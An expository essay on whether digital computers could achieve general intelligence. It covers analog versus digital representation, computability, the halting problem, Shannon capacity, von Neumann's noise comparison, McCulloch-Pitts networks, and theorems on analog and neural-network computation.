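# Can digital logic support the thought that general intelligence needs?

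## What digital, analog and computable mean

Digital computers store and process everything as patterns of discrete states, usually written as 0 and 1. Some philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists hold that human thought has a richness that no such machine can reach. They conclude that a digital computer could never have general intelligence, the ability to handle about as wide a range of cognitive tasks as people can, including new ones. Critics usually respond by asking what a non-digital system would compute or do that a digital one could not. General intelligence in this sense concerns performance, and whether a machine that had it would also understand or feel anything is a separate question.

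Most of the arguments depend on a few ideas from mathematical logic and communications engineering, many of them from the 1930s and 1940s. Words such as "analog" and "computable" have technical meanings in those fields that differ from their everyday ones.

### Digits and magnitudes

A digital system takes its states from a finite set of distinct values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* adds that the states must be unambiguously distinguishable. The voltage on a wire inside a chip fluctuates like any other physical quantity, so designers set thresholds to meet this condition. A circuit treats any voltage in a low band as 0 and any voltage in a high band as 1, then outputs a clean voltage of its own. This keeps small disturbances from adding up from one stage to the next.

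A continuous quantity, by contrast, can take any value within some interval. For example, there are infinitely many possible voltages between 1 volt and 2 volts. *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018) traces the word "analog" to computation by analogy, in which an engineer studies one physical system by setting up another that obeys the same equations and watching what it does. Many people take "analog" to mean simply "continuous", but most of the analog machines that engineers built had both continuous and discrete parts.

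The philosopher Corey Maley thinks the everyday reading is wrong. In *Analog Computation and Representation*, Maley (2020) argues that a system is analog because of how it represents things, and that it need not be continuous. A digital computer stores the number 29 as digits (11101 in binary). An analog computer can represent it as 29 volts on a single circuit element, an example Maley gives in a piece for the British Society for the Philosophy of Science. A bigger number means a bigger voltage, and addition means combining two voltages, without carrying digits from column to column. The magnitude doesn't have to vary smoothly. For example, one component of historical analog computers had rotating hands, like a clock's, that opened and closed a circuit, producing a signal that moved in jumps. Maley builds on the philosopher David Lewis, whose *Analog and Digital* treated the smoothly varying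 voltage as a common kind of analog representation, but not the only one.

The statement that brains are "analog" can mean that they represent things by magnitude or that they vary continuously. Little follows from the first meaning alone about what digital machines can do, because a system that represents by magnitude can still have finitely many states, and a digital machine can copy such a system state by state if its rules are fixed. Any extra power would have to come from another property, and continuity is the usual candidate.

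*Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) gives an analog and a digital program for the equation dx/dt = −λx, which describes anything that decays at a rate proportional to how much of it is left. The analog program is a circuit wired in a loop. An integrator (a circuit that adds up its input over time) starts at 1 volt, and its output passes through a multiplier and back to its input, so the voltage decays continuously, without instructions or steps. The digital program starts with x = 1 and repeats one line of arithmetic, x + dt × (−λx), with a time step dt of 0.01. With λ = 1, a hundred steps give 0.3660, where the exact answer is 0.3679. Steps ten times finer give 0.3677.

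The digital program is a simulation that approximates a system's behavior from a description, to a stated accuracy, and taking more steps makes it more accurate. Maley's *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer* (2022) takes this approximation as proof that digital and analog machines work in fundamentally different ways. That seems right, but it leaves open whether the difference ever affects what they can achieve.

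A computer can simulate something that is not itself a computer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that programs can model rocks and rivers, though few people think rocks and rivers compute. Someone can therefore deny that the brain is a computer and still accept that a computer could simulate it.

### Turing machines and what they cannot compute

In 1936 a "computer" was a person who did calculations by rote, and thousands of them worked in business, government and research. The British mathematician Alan Turing devised the Turing machine as an idealized description of their work. It has a tape, as long as the job requires, divided into squares that each hold a symbol or a blank; a head that reads one square at a time; and a finite table of rules. For each combination of internal state and symbol, a rule specifies what the head writes, which way it moves and which state comes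 next. To add 1 to a binary number, for instance, the head starts at the right-hand end and moves left, turning each 1 into a 0, until it reaches a 0 or a blank, where it writes a 1 and stops. This turns 1011 into 1100.

Turing also showed that one machine can do the work of all the others. This universal Turing machine follows a finite list of instructions on its tape that describes another machine. It is the logical model of the ordinary computer, which can do a different job when someone loads a new program. Unlike any real computer, though, a universal machine has unlimited memory.

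A real number is computable if some Turing machine can generate its decimal digits one after another. All fractions are computable, as are π and e. A function from real numbers to real numbers is computable if a machine can approximate its values to any requested accuracy, given good enough approximations of the input.

Most real numbers are not computable. Every program is a finite string of symbols from a finite alphabet, so all programs can be listed by length, with those of equal length in alphabetical order. The computable numbers can therefore be listed too. Georg Cantor proved in 1874 that no list can contain all the real numbers. His best-known proof, which he found later, takes any list of numbers between 0 and 1 and builds a new number whose first digit differs from the first digit of the first number, whose second digit differs from the second digit of the second number, and so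 on. (Making each new digit 5, or 6 where the listed digit is 5, avoids the problem that some numbers have two decimal forms, such as 0.5 and 0.4999....) The new number differs from every number in the list, so the list is incomplete.

Almost all real numbers are uncomputable. If we list the computable numbers and put an interval of length ε/2 around the first, ε/4 around the second, ε/8 around the third, and so on, the intervals cover every computable number. Their total length is at most ε, which can be as small as we like. A number picked uniformly at random between 0 and 1 is therefore uncomputable with probability 1.

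This is a smaller problem for digital machines than it sounds. A typical uncomputable number has no finite description, so nobody could ask a machine or a person for that particular number. A critic of digital computers needs a task that someone can state but no program can do. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to decide, given the text of any program and an input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever.

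Suppose some program H could always determine correctly whether a given program stops on a given input. A programmer could then write another program, D, that takes the text of a program P and uses H to determine whether P stops when its input is its own text. D loops forever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "runs forever". When D runs on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H outputs. H is wrong about D, so no program can do what H was supposed to do.

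The proof shows that no single method works for every case. Plenty of individual cases are easy, but some are as hard as famous problems in mathematics. For example, a program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes will stop if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. The halting problem also gives an example of an uncomputable number, whose nth binary digit is 1 if the nth program on the list stops and 0 if it does not.

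### The Church-Turing thesis

Turing designed his machine to do everything that a human clerk could do by following rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) calls such a procedure an effective method. It consists of a finite number of exact instructions and gives the result in a finite number of steps if the person makes no errors. A person can carry it out, at least in principle, with only paper and pencil, and it requires no insight, intuition or ingenuity. The Church-Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can calculate whatever a person could calculate by such a method.

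The Church-Turing thesis is a thesis rather than a theorem because nobody can prove that a formal definition matches an informal notion like "effective method". The evidence for it is still strong. The American logician Alonzo Church, working independently of Turing in the same years, proposed two definitions that looked quite different from each other, and both turned out to define the same functions as Turing's. Kurt Gödel had found Church's proposal thoroughly unsatisfactory, but he accepted the idea after seeing Turing's analysis, which he called correct beyond any doubt.

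The thesis covers only what people can do by rote, though it is often stretched further. Its definition of a method excludes insight, so examples of human insight cannot refute it, and the thesis by itself gives no reason to think that insight is computable. It also does not cover brains, weather or any other physical system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that some claims that now go by the thesis's name are only very distantly related to what Church and Turing proposed.

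Two of these related theses matter for the dispute about digital intelligence. According to the physical Church-Turing thesis, no physical system computes anything that a Turing machine cannot, and some versions add that a Turing machine can simulate every physical process. According to the extended Church-Turing thesis, a Turing machine can simulate any reasonable physical computer with at most a polynomial increase in resources, such as the square or cube of the original number of steps. Someone can accept the original Church-Turing thesis and reject both.

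### How a continuous signal becomes digits

To record a sound digitally, a converter measures the signal at regular intervals (sampling) and rounds each measurement to the nearest value on a finite list (quantization). Both operations seem to lose information, since the signal surely varies between measurements.

Sampling a signal need not lose information. According to the sampling theorem, if a signal contains no frequencies above W hertz (cycles per second), samples taken at any rate above 2W a second determine the whole curve, including every value between the samples. This works because a signal without high frequencies cannot change arbitrarily between samples, and adding together smooth pulses, one for each sample, rebuilds it exactly. Slower sampling loses information. At 40,000 samples a second, a tone of 30,000 hertz gives the same samples as a tone of 10,000 hertz, so engineers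 filter out frequencies too high for the sampling rate first. The theorem assumes a perfectly sharp upper limit on frequency, which no signal of finite length has, so in practice a small error remains.

Quantization does discard something, and how much that matters depends on noise. If random fluctuations shift a voltage by a thousandth of a volt, then digits for millionths of a volt mostly record the fluctuations. Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory, put a figure on this in 1948:

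C = W log₂(1 + S/N)

W is the width of the channel's frequency range in hertz, S is the average power of the signal, and N is the power of the noise. The formula assumes that the noise is random, follows a bell curve and is equally strong at every frequency in that range. C is the capacity in bits per second, the highest rate at which the channel can carry information with as few errors as desired.

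A signal that uses frequencies up to 20,000 hertz, roughly the limit of human hearing, and has 100,000 times the power of the noise can carry at most about 332,000 bits a second. This is 20,000 times the base-2 logarithm of 100,001, which is about 16.6. At 40,000 samples a second, each sample carries about 8.3 bits, enough to distinguish about 316 levels. Reducing the noise power to a tenth adds only about 66,000 bits a second, and the capacity becomes infinite only when the noise power is zero.

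A continuous quantity therefore offers unlimited information only where there is no noise. The formula limits how much information a receiver can reliably recover, but it does not show that detail smaller than the noise has no effect on what a physical system does next.

### Noise in one machine, rounding in the other

In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a lecture from September 1948, the mathematician John von Neumann compared analog and digital machines. He observed that an analog multiplier always produces the product of two numbers plus a small unknown quantity, the noise of the mechanism. A digital machine can find all twenty digits of the product of two ten-digit numbers. But if it has room for only ten digits, it has to drop the last ten before it can go on, so it also carries forward the product plus a small error.

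Multiplying the same two numbers always gives the same rounding error, so the error is not truly random. But it varies so irregularly from one multiplication to the next that von Neumann thought it reasonable to treat it as random. The year before, he and Herman Goldstine had calculated in *Numerical Inverting of Matrices of High Order* (1947) that ordinary rounding is off by at most half a unit in the last place, and typically by about 0.29 of a unit. They classed these errors with the noise of analog devices.

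A ten-digit digital machine has a rounding error of about one part in ten billion, which is far smaller than the noise in analog machines. Von Neumann put the noise of the best mechanical analog devices at about one part in 10,000 or 100,000 of the largest signal, and that of electrical ones at rarely much better than one part in 100. Precision is also harder to improve in an analog machine. He rated a precision of one in 1,000 as easy, one in 10,000 as somewhat difficult, one in 100,000 as very difficult, and one in a million as impossible with the technology of the day. In a digital machine, each of those steps takes one more decimal place, and each added place enlarges the machine by a smaller fraction. Going from three places to four makes the machine 33 percent bigger, while going from ten to eleven makes it only 10 percent bigger.

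Long calculations need the extra digits because errors grow at each step. An error that grows by 5 percent per step is a billion times larger after 425 steps. Von Neumann and Goldstine estimated that finding the inverse of a 15-by-15 table of numbers usually loses eight decimal digits of precision, and that a 150-by-150 table loses twelve.

Von Neumann concluded that the difference in noise between the two kinds of machine is "not qualitative at all; it is quantitative". His conclusion is about accuracy and does not affect Maley's point that the machines represent numbers in different ways. It does count against the common complaint that digital machines merely approximate continuous quantities, because analog machines approximate them too, and more coarsely. Digital machines are still more precise. *Analog Computing for the 21st Century* (2023) gives the typical resolution of an analog computer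 as one part in 1,000 to one part in 10,000, or about 10 to 13 bits. The standard format for scientific work on digital machines has 53 bits of precision.

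## The claim that digital logic is too poor for thought, and the demand to say what is missing

George Dyson, a historian of technology, writes in Edge's *Analog...The Revolution That Dares Not Speak Its Name* that no individual deterministic machine "will ever think in the sense that we think". A deterministic machine is one whose current state and input determine what it does next. Dyson believes creative, intuitive thinking needs machines that can make mistakes, abandon logic from one moment to the next, and learn. He also argues from biology. Living things store information digitally, in the order of the chemical units along a strand of DNA. A code in which one small change alters an instruction suits evolution, which tries out variants over generations. But Dyson argues that this property would be a crippling handicap in a system that has to control a body from one millisecond to the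 next, and that analog processes are far more robust for this task.

Digital machines can have most of the properties on this list. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing described digital computers with a random element, such as an instruction to throw a die and store the result. An observer usually couldn't tell whether a machine had one, because a program that bases its choices on the digits of π looks much the same. Turing also distinguished errors of functioning, in which a part fails, from errors of conclusion, in which a machine works as designed but outputs something false. A program that generalizes from examples will sometimes make errors of conclusion.

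Von Neumann noted that a nerve signals pressure by its rate of firing, perhaps 125 impulses a second for a high pressure and 71 for a lower one, so losing one impulse hardly matters, whereas one wrong digit can ruin a written number. This robustness comes from redundancy. Counting to a million takes a million pulses, while writing the number in binary takes about 20 digits. Digital machines can use redundancy too. In von Neumann's example, a machine that makes one error in every 10 billion operations would make about 100 in a problem with a trillion operations, which makes it useless for that problem. If three such machines compare results after every operation and adopt the majority result, the chance of failure over the whole problem is about one in 33 million.

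Dyson's conclusion is also milder than his opening. He allows that thinking machines may be analog devices running as higher-level processes on digital components, and he suspects that digital computers may eventually think, "but only by growing up to become analog computers, first". On that view, the system running on the chips has to be organized differently, but the chips can stay digital, so a digital computer could in principle be generally intelligent.

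The philosopher Dorothea Olkowski, in *The brain is not a computer* (2026), goes further and denies that thought is computation at all. The claim is bluntest in the magazine's summary of her article, which describes the brain's signaling as too chemically complex, too slow-acting and too entangled with the whole body to reduce to "simple yes/no binary logic". The article is mostly about consciousness and emotion. Olkowski draws on the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who traced basic emotions such as fear, rage and playfulness to the brainstem, the oldest part of the brain, and on Mark Solms, who thinks consciousness arises there too. In an interview quoted in Science and Culture Today's *Could This Be One of Science's Biggest Mistakes?* (2026), Solms says that damage to about two cubic millimeters of the brainstem's core abolishes consciousness, while children born without a cerebral cortex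 still wake, sleep and respond emotionally to their surroundings.

This is evidence about which part of the brain consciousness depends on, but it doesn't show that a digital machine could copy the cortex and not the brainstem. Chemical complexity would make a simulation need more computation, and slowness would, if anything, make it easier. The phrase about yes/no logic also confuses the simplicity of the parts with the simplicity of the whole. The Manchester computer that Turing used in 1950 stored about 165,000 binary digits, so it had about 2^165,000 possible states, a number with almost 50,000 digits. Turing thought complaints about machines' narrow range of behavior were really complaints about their small storage.

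Other recent proposals describe how brains differ from computers without naming a task that computers can't do. TechRadar's *Why 0s and 1s aren't enough* covers a theory by Gerard Marx and Chaim Gilon in which memory depends on neurons, on neighboring cells called astrocytes, and on chemicals such as metal ions and neurotransmitters. Marx and Gilon argue that binary code cannot capture the emotional side of memory, but they don't deny that AI can do increasingly sophisticated intellectual work. In SciTechDaily's *The Brain's Strange Way of Computing Could Explain Consciousness*, proponents of a framework called biological computationalism list three features of computation in brains: it mixes discrete events with continuous change, it has no clean boundary between software and hardware, and tight energy limits shape it at every level. All of these claims could be true even if a digital machine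 could do every task a brain can.

### Networks of yes-or-no units

The demand to say what a digital machine would lack goes back to a theory of the brain that treated neurons as yes-or-no devices. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts published it in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943). They assumed that a neuron either fires or doesn't, that time passes in equal steps, and that the wiring never changes. A neuron fires if enough of its excitatory inputs fired one step earlier and none of its inhibitory inputs did. With two excitatory inputs, a neuron that needs only one of them computes "or", and a neuron that needs both computes "and". An inhibitory input supplies "not".

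McCulloch and Pitts worked through an odd fact about skin. A cold object that touches the skin for a moment and then goes away produces a brief feeling of heat, while longer contact feels only cold. Suppose one receptor responds to heat and another to cold. The rules might then be:

- Feel heat now if the heat receptor fired one step ago, or if the cold receptor fired three steps ago and did not fire two steps ago.
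- Feel cold now if the cold receptor fired both one and two steps ago.

Four neurons besides the two receptors are enough. Neuron A repeats the cold receptor's signal one step later. Neuron B fires if A has just fired and the cold receptor has not, which means the cold has just stopped. The "heat" neuron fires after either B or the heat receptor fires, and the "cold" neuron fires after A and the cold receptor fire together.

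The method works for any condition built with "and", "or" and "not" from facts about which inputs fired at particular past steps. Some network without loops can detect each such condition after a fixed delay, as long as the condition is false when every input has been silent, because these neurons never fire unprompted. Networks with loops can also keep a signal circulating, so they can respond to events however long ago they happened.

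McCulloch and Pitts did not offer this as a description of real neurons. They thought some short-term changes in a neuron's responsiveness came from continuous changes in its threshold, which depended on electrical and chemical conditions. They argued that a network with fixed thresholds could stand in for a changing one, but added that neither of them "conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation". Their networks are also weaker than Turing machines, as they knew. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini (2004), in *The First Computational Theory of Mind and Brain*, corrects the common claim that the networks can compute anything a Turing machine can. A network of n neurons has at most 2^n states and no tape to write on, so it cannot, for instance, check whether the brackets match in expressions of unlimited length.

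### Von Neumann's challenge

In his September 1948 lecture, von Neumann argued from the McCulloch-Pitts theorem that a suitable finite network can do anything that someone can describe completely and unambiguously in words. He said the theorem "puts an end to" the common claim that the nervous system's functions are too complicated for any ordinary mechanism, and to attempts to name functions that show this.

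A more famous version comes from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who heard von Neumann speak about computers at Princeton, also in 1948. Jaynes recalled in *Probability Theory* (2003) that someone in the audience asked whether a mere machine could really think. In his account, von Neumann replied that if the questioner would say precisely what a machine could not do, "then I can always make a machine which will do just that!" The exact words depend on one listener's memory, published 55 years after the talk, but the attribution is plausible because the September lecture contains the same idea at length.

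Von Neumann's challenge holds if the critic must describe a step-by-step procedure, because such a description is nearly a program already. It fails if the critic only has to state a task precisely. The halting problem, for example, can be stated in one sentence, but no program solves it. Nobody has shown that people can solve it in general either, so it isn't evidence that people can do more than machines.

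Jaynes anticipated this kind of objection and wrote that machines cannot perform only those operations that we cannot describe in detail or that would take infinitely many steps. To objections based on Gödel's theorem or Turing machines that never stop, he replied that the human brain exists and does the thinking. That answer assumes that the brain is a machine in the relevant sense. Brains show that some physical system can think, but the critics of digital computers already accept that and deny that a digital system can.

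### Turing's reply about continuity

In *Alan Turing and Neural Computation* on The Brains Blog, Piccinini traces how Turing changed his mind about what kind of machine the brain is. In a 1947 lecture Turing implied that brains are digital computing machines, and in 1948 he called them probably continuous, though very similar to much discrete machinery. By 1950 he thought the nervous system was "certainly not a discrete-state machine". The same year McCulloch, Pitts, von Neumann and others argued about the same question at a conference in the United States and noticed they were using "digital" and "analog" in at least three senses. Pitts remarked that the two were not logical opposites, so brains could be a third kind of thing.

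So the reply that Turing gave in 1950 concedes the critics' premise. A small error in the size of an impulse reaching a neuron, Turing accepted, can make a large difference to the impulse that leaves it, and someone might infer that no discrete machine could mimic the nervous system. He answered with a simpler continuous machine, the differential analyzer, which solved equations by physical means such as the turning of disks. Some analyzers typed their answers. Asked for the value of π, an analyzer gives a figure that is slightly off, and a digital computer cannot predict exactly which one. But it can give the right sort of answer by picking at random from a list:

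| Answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| 3.12 | 0.05 |
| 3.13 | 0.15 |
| 3.14 | 0.55 |
| 3.15 | 0.19 |
| 3.16 | 0.06 |

An interrogator who saw only the typed answers would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart. This is the setting of Turing's imitation game, where an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

The example shows that a digital machine can match a continuous system's behavior without predicting each of its outputs. The machine needs only to produce outputs with about the right probabilities, and the analyzer itself might not repeat its answer if asked again. So being continuous does not make a system impossible to imitate. The example is much less help in building the imitation. The probabilities are easy to write down for π because the answers cluster around a known number, but for a person halfway through an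 argument about politics or a sonnet, the whole difficulty is working out which replies are likely. Turing's reply also doesn't address the objection that good imitation is irrelevant.

### Four ways to answer the demand

A critic might name a function that people can compute and no Turing machine can. The physicist Roger Penrose does so by appealing to Gödel's theorem and mathematical insight. Observing people can't establish this claim by itself, because a person gives only finitely many answers in a lifetime, and some program can reproduce any finite list. The critic needs either a proof that human reasoning gets every case right, while every program must fail on at least one, or a well-tested physical theory that allows uncomputable processes, along with evidence that brains use them.

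Another possible answer is that a digital machine could compute whatever a brain computes, but only with impractical amounts of time, memory or energy. The critic then has to name a task and show how the resources it needs grow with its size, for the best digital method as well as the most obvious one, with the digital and analog systems held to the same accuracy and noise. If the digital system needed a fixed multiple of the analog system's resources, engineers might be able to reduce that multiple. Exponential growth would be far more serious. If the number of steps doubled with each added unit of size, a task of size 300 would take about 2 × 10^90 steps, far more than any computer could carry out. Such growth would also contradict the extended Church-Turing thesis if the analog system needed only modest resources.

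Some critics say that nobody can model the process at all. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue this on the grounds that brains are complex systems, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the computer scientist Peter Denning argue that skilled people do things that nobody can put into rules. Past failures to find a model are weak evidence for this. Turing wrote a small program for the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next one. If the rule behind a small deterministic program can be that hard to work out from its behaviour, the rules behind a brain's behaviour certainly could be too.

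Turing also distinguished rules of conduct, such as stopping at a red light, from laws of behavior, such as squeaking when pinched. He agreed that no list of rules of conduct could cover every situation. But people might still obey laws of behavior that they don't know about, and he knew of no circumstances in which we could say we had searched long enough to conclude that there are none. So the critic would have to show that every model must fail, and that intelligence depends on the details that models miss. Human brains differ in countless details and are all intelligent, so an intelligent machine presumably doesn't have to copy any one of them exactly.

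The last answer is that a digital machine might behave just like a person and still lack meaning or experience. The philosopher John Searle holds that running a program is never enough for understanding, and Marx and Gilon's emphasis on emotion suggests a similar view. No test of behavior could confirm or refute this view, so its supporters need to explain what produces understanding or feeling and why digital systems lack it. Even if they are right, a digital machine could still have general intelligence, because general intelligence is a matter of performance.

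### A table of every conversation

The demand for a specification has a simple mathematical argument behind it. Consider a typed conversation of at most 10,000 characters, or about 1,700 English words, from a keyboard with 100 symbols. One of the symbols is a blank that fills any unused space. The number of possible texts is

100^10,000 = 10^20,000.

This number is enormous but finite. A table could therefore list all these texts and, next to each one that could be an unfinished conversation, a reply that an intelligent person might give. If people would reply in different ways, the table can list several replies with probabilities, as in Turing's example of π. A program that looks up the conversation so far and prints the reply would converse as well as the person. Every finite table is computable, so the function from conversations to replies is computable too. Raising the limit to a trillion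 characters, more than anyone could type in a lifetime, makes the table longer, but it is still finite. Turing had similarly used tables to describe any machine with finitely many states so that a digital computer could mimic it.

The argument proves that every conversation of limited length is computable, and it is hard to dispute because it assumes nothing about how brains work. A critic who thinks that people compute something no Turing machine can must therefore point to a task with no such limit, or to something that a finite record of behavior cannot capture.

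The lookup-table argument is only weak support for the claim that real machines could think. Suppose brains contained some exotic component that solved the halting problem, which is to tell whether any given program eventually stops. A table could still list the right answer for every program of up to 10,000 characters, so the argument would be unaffected. But it doesn't show how to fill in the table. For each maximum length, a correct table exists, and so does a program that contains it, but no single program can produce all of these tables, because it would then solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

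The table is also too large to build, since it would have 10^20,000 entries and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. A useful program has to be vastly shorter than the table, but most tables have no short program. Even if each entry were only a yes or a no, there would be 2^(10^20,000) ways to fill in the table. There are fewer than 2^1,000,000,001 programs of up to a billion binary digits, so almost no table has a program that short. The table for human conversation is far from typical, because a human brain, which is tiny compared with the table, produces the replies. Turing guessed that a billion binary digits of storage would be enough to play the imitation game well, and he may have been right, but the table argument doesn't support his guess.

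After von Neumann's 1948 lecture, the neurophysiologist Ralph Gerard asked whether there was a catch in requiring the critic to put the function into words. Von Neumann answered that scientists could probably describe the outward functions of the nervous system in 10 or 20 years, and then use the McCulloch-Pitts theorem to draw a network that performed them. He suspected that this network would be much larger than a real brain, and possibly "too large to fit into the physical universe". The real problem, he said, was to find a network that would fit into the volume of a human brain and run on the body's energy supply. The theorem does not address the network's size or energy use.

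### Whether the demand is fair

Von Neumann raised a second doubt in the lecture, about description itself. He asked how one would describe the ability to recognize triangles. Triangles with straight sides are easy to describe, but people also recognize triangles with curved sides, triangles with gaps in their outlines, and triangles suggested only by a patch of shading. A full catalogue would be very long and probably vague about borderline cases, and recognizing triangles is a tiny part of the general ability to see that one thing resembles another. He thought that looking for a precise verbal definition of visual analogy might well be futile, and that the simplest description might be the pattern of connections in the visual part of the brain.

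If he was right, it is unreasonable to demand that a critic say precisely what a machine would lack, because the shortest description of some human abilities may be a drawing of the brain that has them. Defenders of digital intelligence cannot specify human thought either, so if the lack of a specification counted against the critic, it would count equally against anyone who says that thought is computable.

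However, this doubt does not show that digital machines cannot recognize visual analogies. A wiring diagram is a description, though an unwieldy one. If a diagram of finite precision captures what matters about the visual brain, a digital machine could in principle work from it. Whether finite precision is enough depends on the brain, not on the length of a verbal definition.

It is more reasonable to ask critics only to name a difference between people and digital machines, without having to explain it. If a critic says that people can recognize a friend's face in poor light and no digital machine can, engineers can test the claim by trying to build a machine that does it. A claim that some task takes exponentially more steps on digital hardware can also be tested. A critic who says only that thought is richer than 0s and 1s, without naming a task, a difference in the number of steps or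 a physical process, hasn't yet made a claim about performance that anyone can check.

Engineers don't need a full specification either. Turing calculated that sixty programmers working at his speed could write a program of about a billion digits by hand in fifty years, if they threw nothing away. He thought it would be quicker to write a program that simulated a child's mind and then educate it. He expected that the machine's teacher would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it. Modern image-recognition programs learn from examples in much this way, without anyone writing down what makes a picture resemble a cat. A learning system still needs guidance, such as examples, rewards or a person who can recognize a good answer. But recognizing a good answer is far easier than defining one, which greatly weakens the argument that people can't build what they can't describe.

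A defender can defeat an argument that digital general intelligence is impossible by finding one step that doesn't follow, as Turing did with the step from continuity to impossibility, but the conclusion could still be true for some other reason. Showing that digital general intelligence is possible requires either good evidence that a digital machine of realistic size could reproduce whatever in the brain makes people intelligent, or a different design that works. Turing admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" and had therefore taken such pains to point out the fallacies in opposing views. He thought the only really satisfactory support for his view would come from waiting until the end of the century and then trying the experiment.

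## Theorems about machines that compute with continuous quantities

The standard mathematical model of analog computing is based on the differential analyzer, Turing's example of a continuous machine. In 1876 Lord Kelvin suggested linking integrators together to solve differential equations, but mechanical problems delayed the first analyzer until 1931, when Vannevar Bush's group built one at MIT. *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* recounts that Shannon worked on the machine to pay for his studies and in 1941 published an idealized version of it, the general purpose analog computer.

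Shannon's model has four kinds of parts: adders, multipliers, integrators and constant units, which each output a fixed number. Wires connect the parts and may form loops.

The outputs of the integrators are y₁, y₂ and so on. Each integrator's input is the rate at which its output changes. Adders, multipliers and constants produce that input from the outputs, and they can only produce polynomials, such as 3y₁y₂ − y₂² + 5. The circuit therefore solves a system of equations y′ = p(y), in which each quantity changes at a rate that is a polynomial in all of them. Conversely, an engineer can build a circuit for any system of this form.

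Polynomial differential equations can produce functions that are not polynomials. Two integrators in a loop, with y₁′ = y₂ and y₂′ = −y₁, produce a sine and a cosine. The equation y′ = −y², starting from 1, produces 1/(1 + t) without a division unit. The equation y′ = y(1 − y), starting from 1/2, produces the S-shaped curve that many artificial neural networks use.

### Generating a function and computing it

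A machine of this kind generates a function in real time, so it must output the value for t at time t. It cannot generate some ordinary functions, such as the Gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers between the integers (Γ(5) is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24). Every function the analog computer generates satisfies a polynomial equation that links it to its own derivatives, and Otto Hölder proved in 1887 that the Gamma function satisfies no such equation. A digital computer can still calculate the Gamma function to any number of digits. The mathematician Lee Rubel called Shannon's model "a limited machine" and proposed an extended one.

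But digital computers don't work in real time either. They take an input, run for a while, and give a more accurate answer if they run for longer. An analog computer can do the same if the input sets a starting value and the answer is the value that some wire settles toward. For example, in the equation y′ = x − y², with x held fixed, any positive y moves toward √x. With x = 2 and y starting at 1, y is within 0.03 of √2 after one unit of time and within 0.0000004 after five. Daniel Graça showed in 2004 that the Gamma function is also computable under this definition.

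In 2007 Olivier Bournez, Manuel Campagnolo, Graça and Emmanuel Hainry proved that a Turing machine can compute a function on a compact domain, such as the numbers from 0 to 1 inclusive, if and only if a general purpose analog computer can. This is the theorem as Bournez states it in Ulmann and colleagues.

One half of this is unsurprising, because a digital program can follow a polynomial differential equation in small steps and keep track of its error. The other half requires a smoothly changing circuit to behave like a machine that works in steps. The survey does this with two variables that change in turn. During the first half of each unit of time, y₁ moves toward f(y₂) while y₂ stays still, and during the second half y₂ moves toward y₁. If f is the rule that takes a Turing machine from one configuration to the next, with configurations coded as whole numbers, then reading the circuit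 once per unit of time gives the machine's successive configurations. The circuit rounds each value before using it, so small errors don't build up, much as thresholds restore the voltages in a chip. A polynomial version has to use smooth substitutes for the rounding and the switching.

The analog machine has the Turing machine's limits as well as its powers. A device that could always tell whether the solution of a polynomial differential equation will ever enter a given region could also solve the halting problem, so no program can do this for every equation. This doesn't show that continuous systems are more powerful than digital ones, because a computer can run any program step by step even though no program can answer every such question about programs.

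The theorem also applies outside electronics. Two chemicals usually react at a rate proportional to the product of their concentrations, so chemical reactions obey polynomial differential equations too. Ulmann and colleagues report that networks of chemical reactions with continuous concentrations have exactly the power of Turing machines. This counts against the idea that the brain's chemistry is too rich for binary logic, at least where these equations describe that chemistry. *Polynomial Time Corresponds to Solutions of Polynomial Ordinary Differential Equations* (Bournez, Graça and Pouly, 2016) extends the equivalence to speed, measuring computation time by the length of the curve a solution traces.

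Continuity by itself therefore adds nothing to what a machine can compute. But the equivalence with Turing machines holds only if the machine's constants are computable numbers. A constant unit set to an uncomputable number would output that number, which no Turing machine can compute.

### Putting the answers in a weight

The best-known model that can compute more than a Turing machine is a neural network studied by Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag. It has a fixed number of units, which all update at each step. Each unit multiplies the values of the other units and the inputs by fixed numbers called weights, adds the results and a constant, and clips the total to the range from 0 to 1.

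The computing power of such a network depends on its weights. If they are all integers, every unit that starts at 0 or 1 only ever takes those two values, so the network has finitely many states, like the networks of McCulloch and Pitts. Siegelmann and Sontag (1992) proved in *On the Computational Power of Neural Nets* that networks with fractions as weights can simulate every Turing machine, and that about 1,000 units are enough to simulate a universal one. Because the number of units is fixed and the tape can grow without limit, the network has to encode the tape in the numerical values of its units.

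One way to do this is to write 0 as the digit 1 and 1 as the digit 3 in base 4. The string 101 becomes 0.313 in base 4, or 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 55/64. To read the first symbol, a unit multiplies this number by 4, subtracts 2 and clips the result, which gives 1 if the digit is 3 and 0 if it is 1. To remove that symbol, the network multiplies the number by 4 and subtracts the digit. To add a symbol to the front, it divides the number by 4 and adds a quarter of the new digit. The units already perform all of these operations. As the tape grows, the number needs more digits, so this network relies on unlimited precision just as a Turing machine relies on unlimited tape.

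Siegelmann and Sontag (1993), in *Analog Computation via Neural Networks*, proved that the networks can answer every yes-or-no question about strings of symbols, even uncomputable questions, if their weights can be any real numbers and the number of steps can grow exponentially with the length of the string. One irrational weight is enough, because its digits can store the right answer for every string. There are only 2^n binary strings of length n, so the answers for each length fit in a finite table, and the digits can list these tables one after another.

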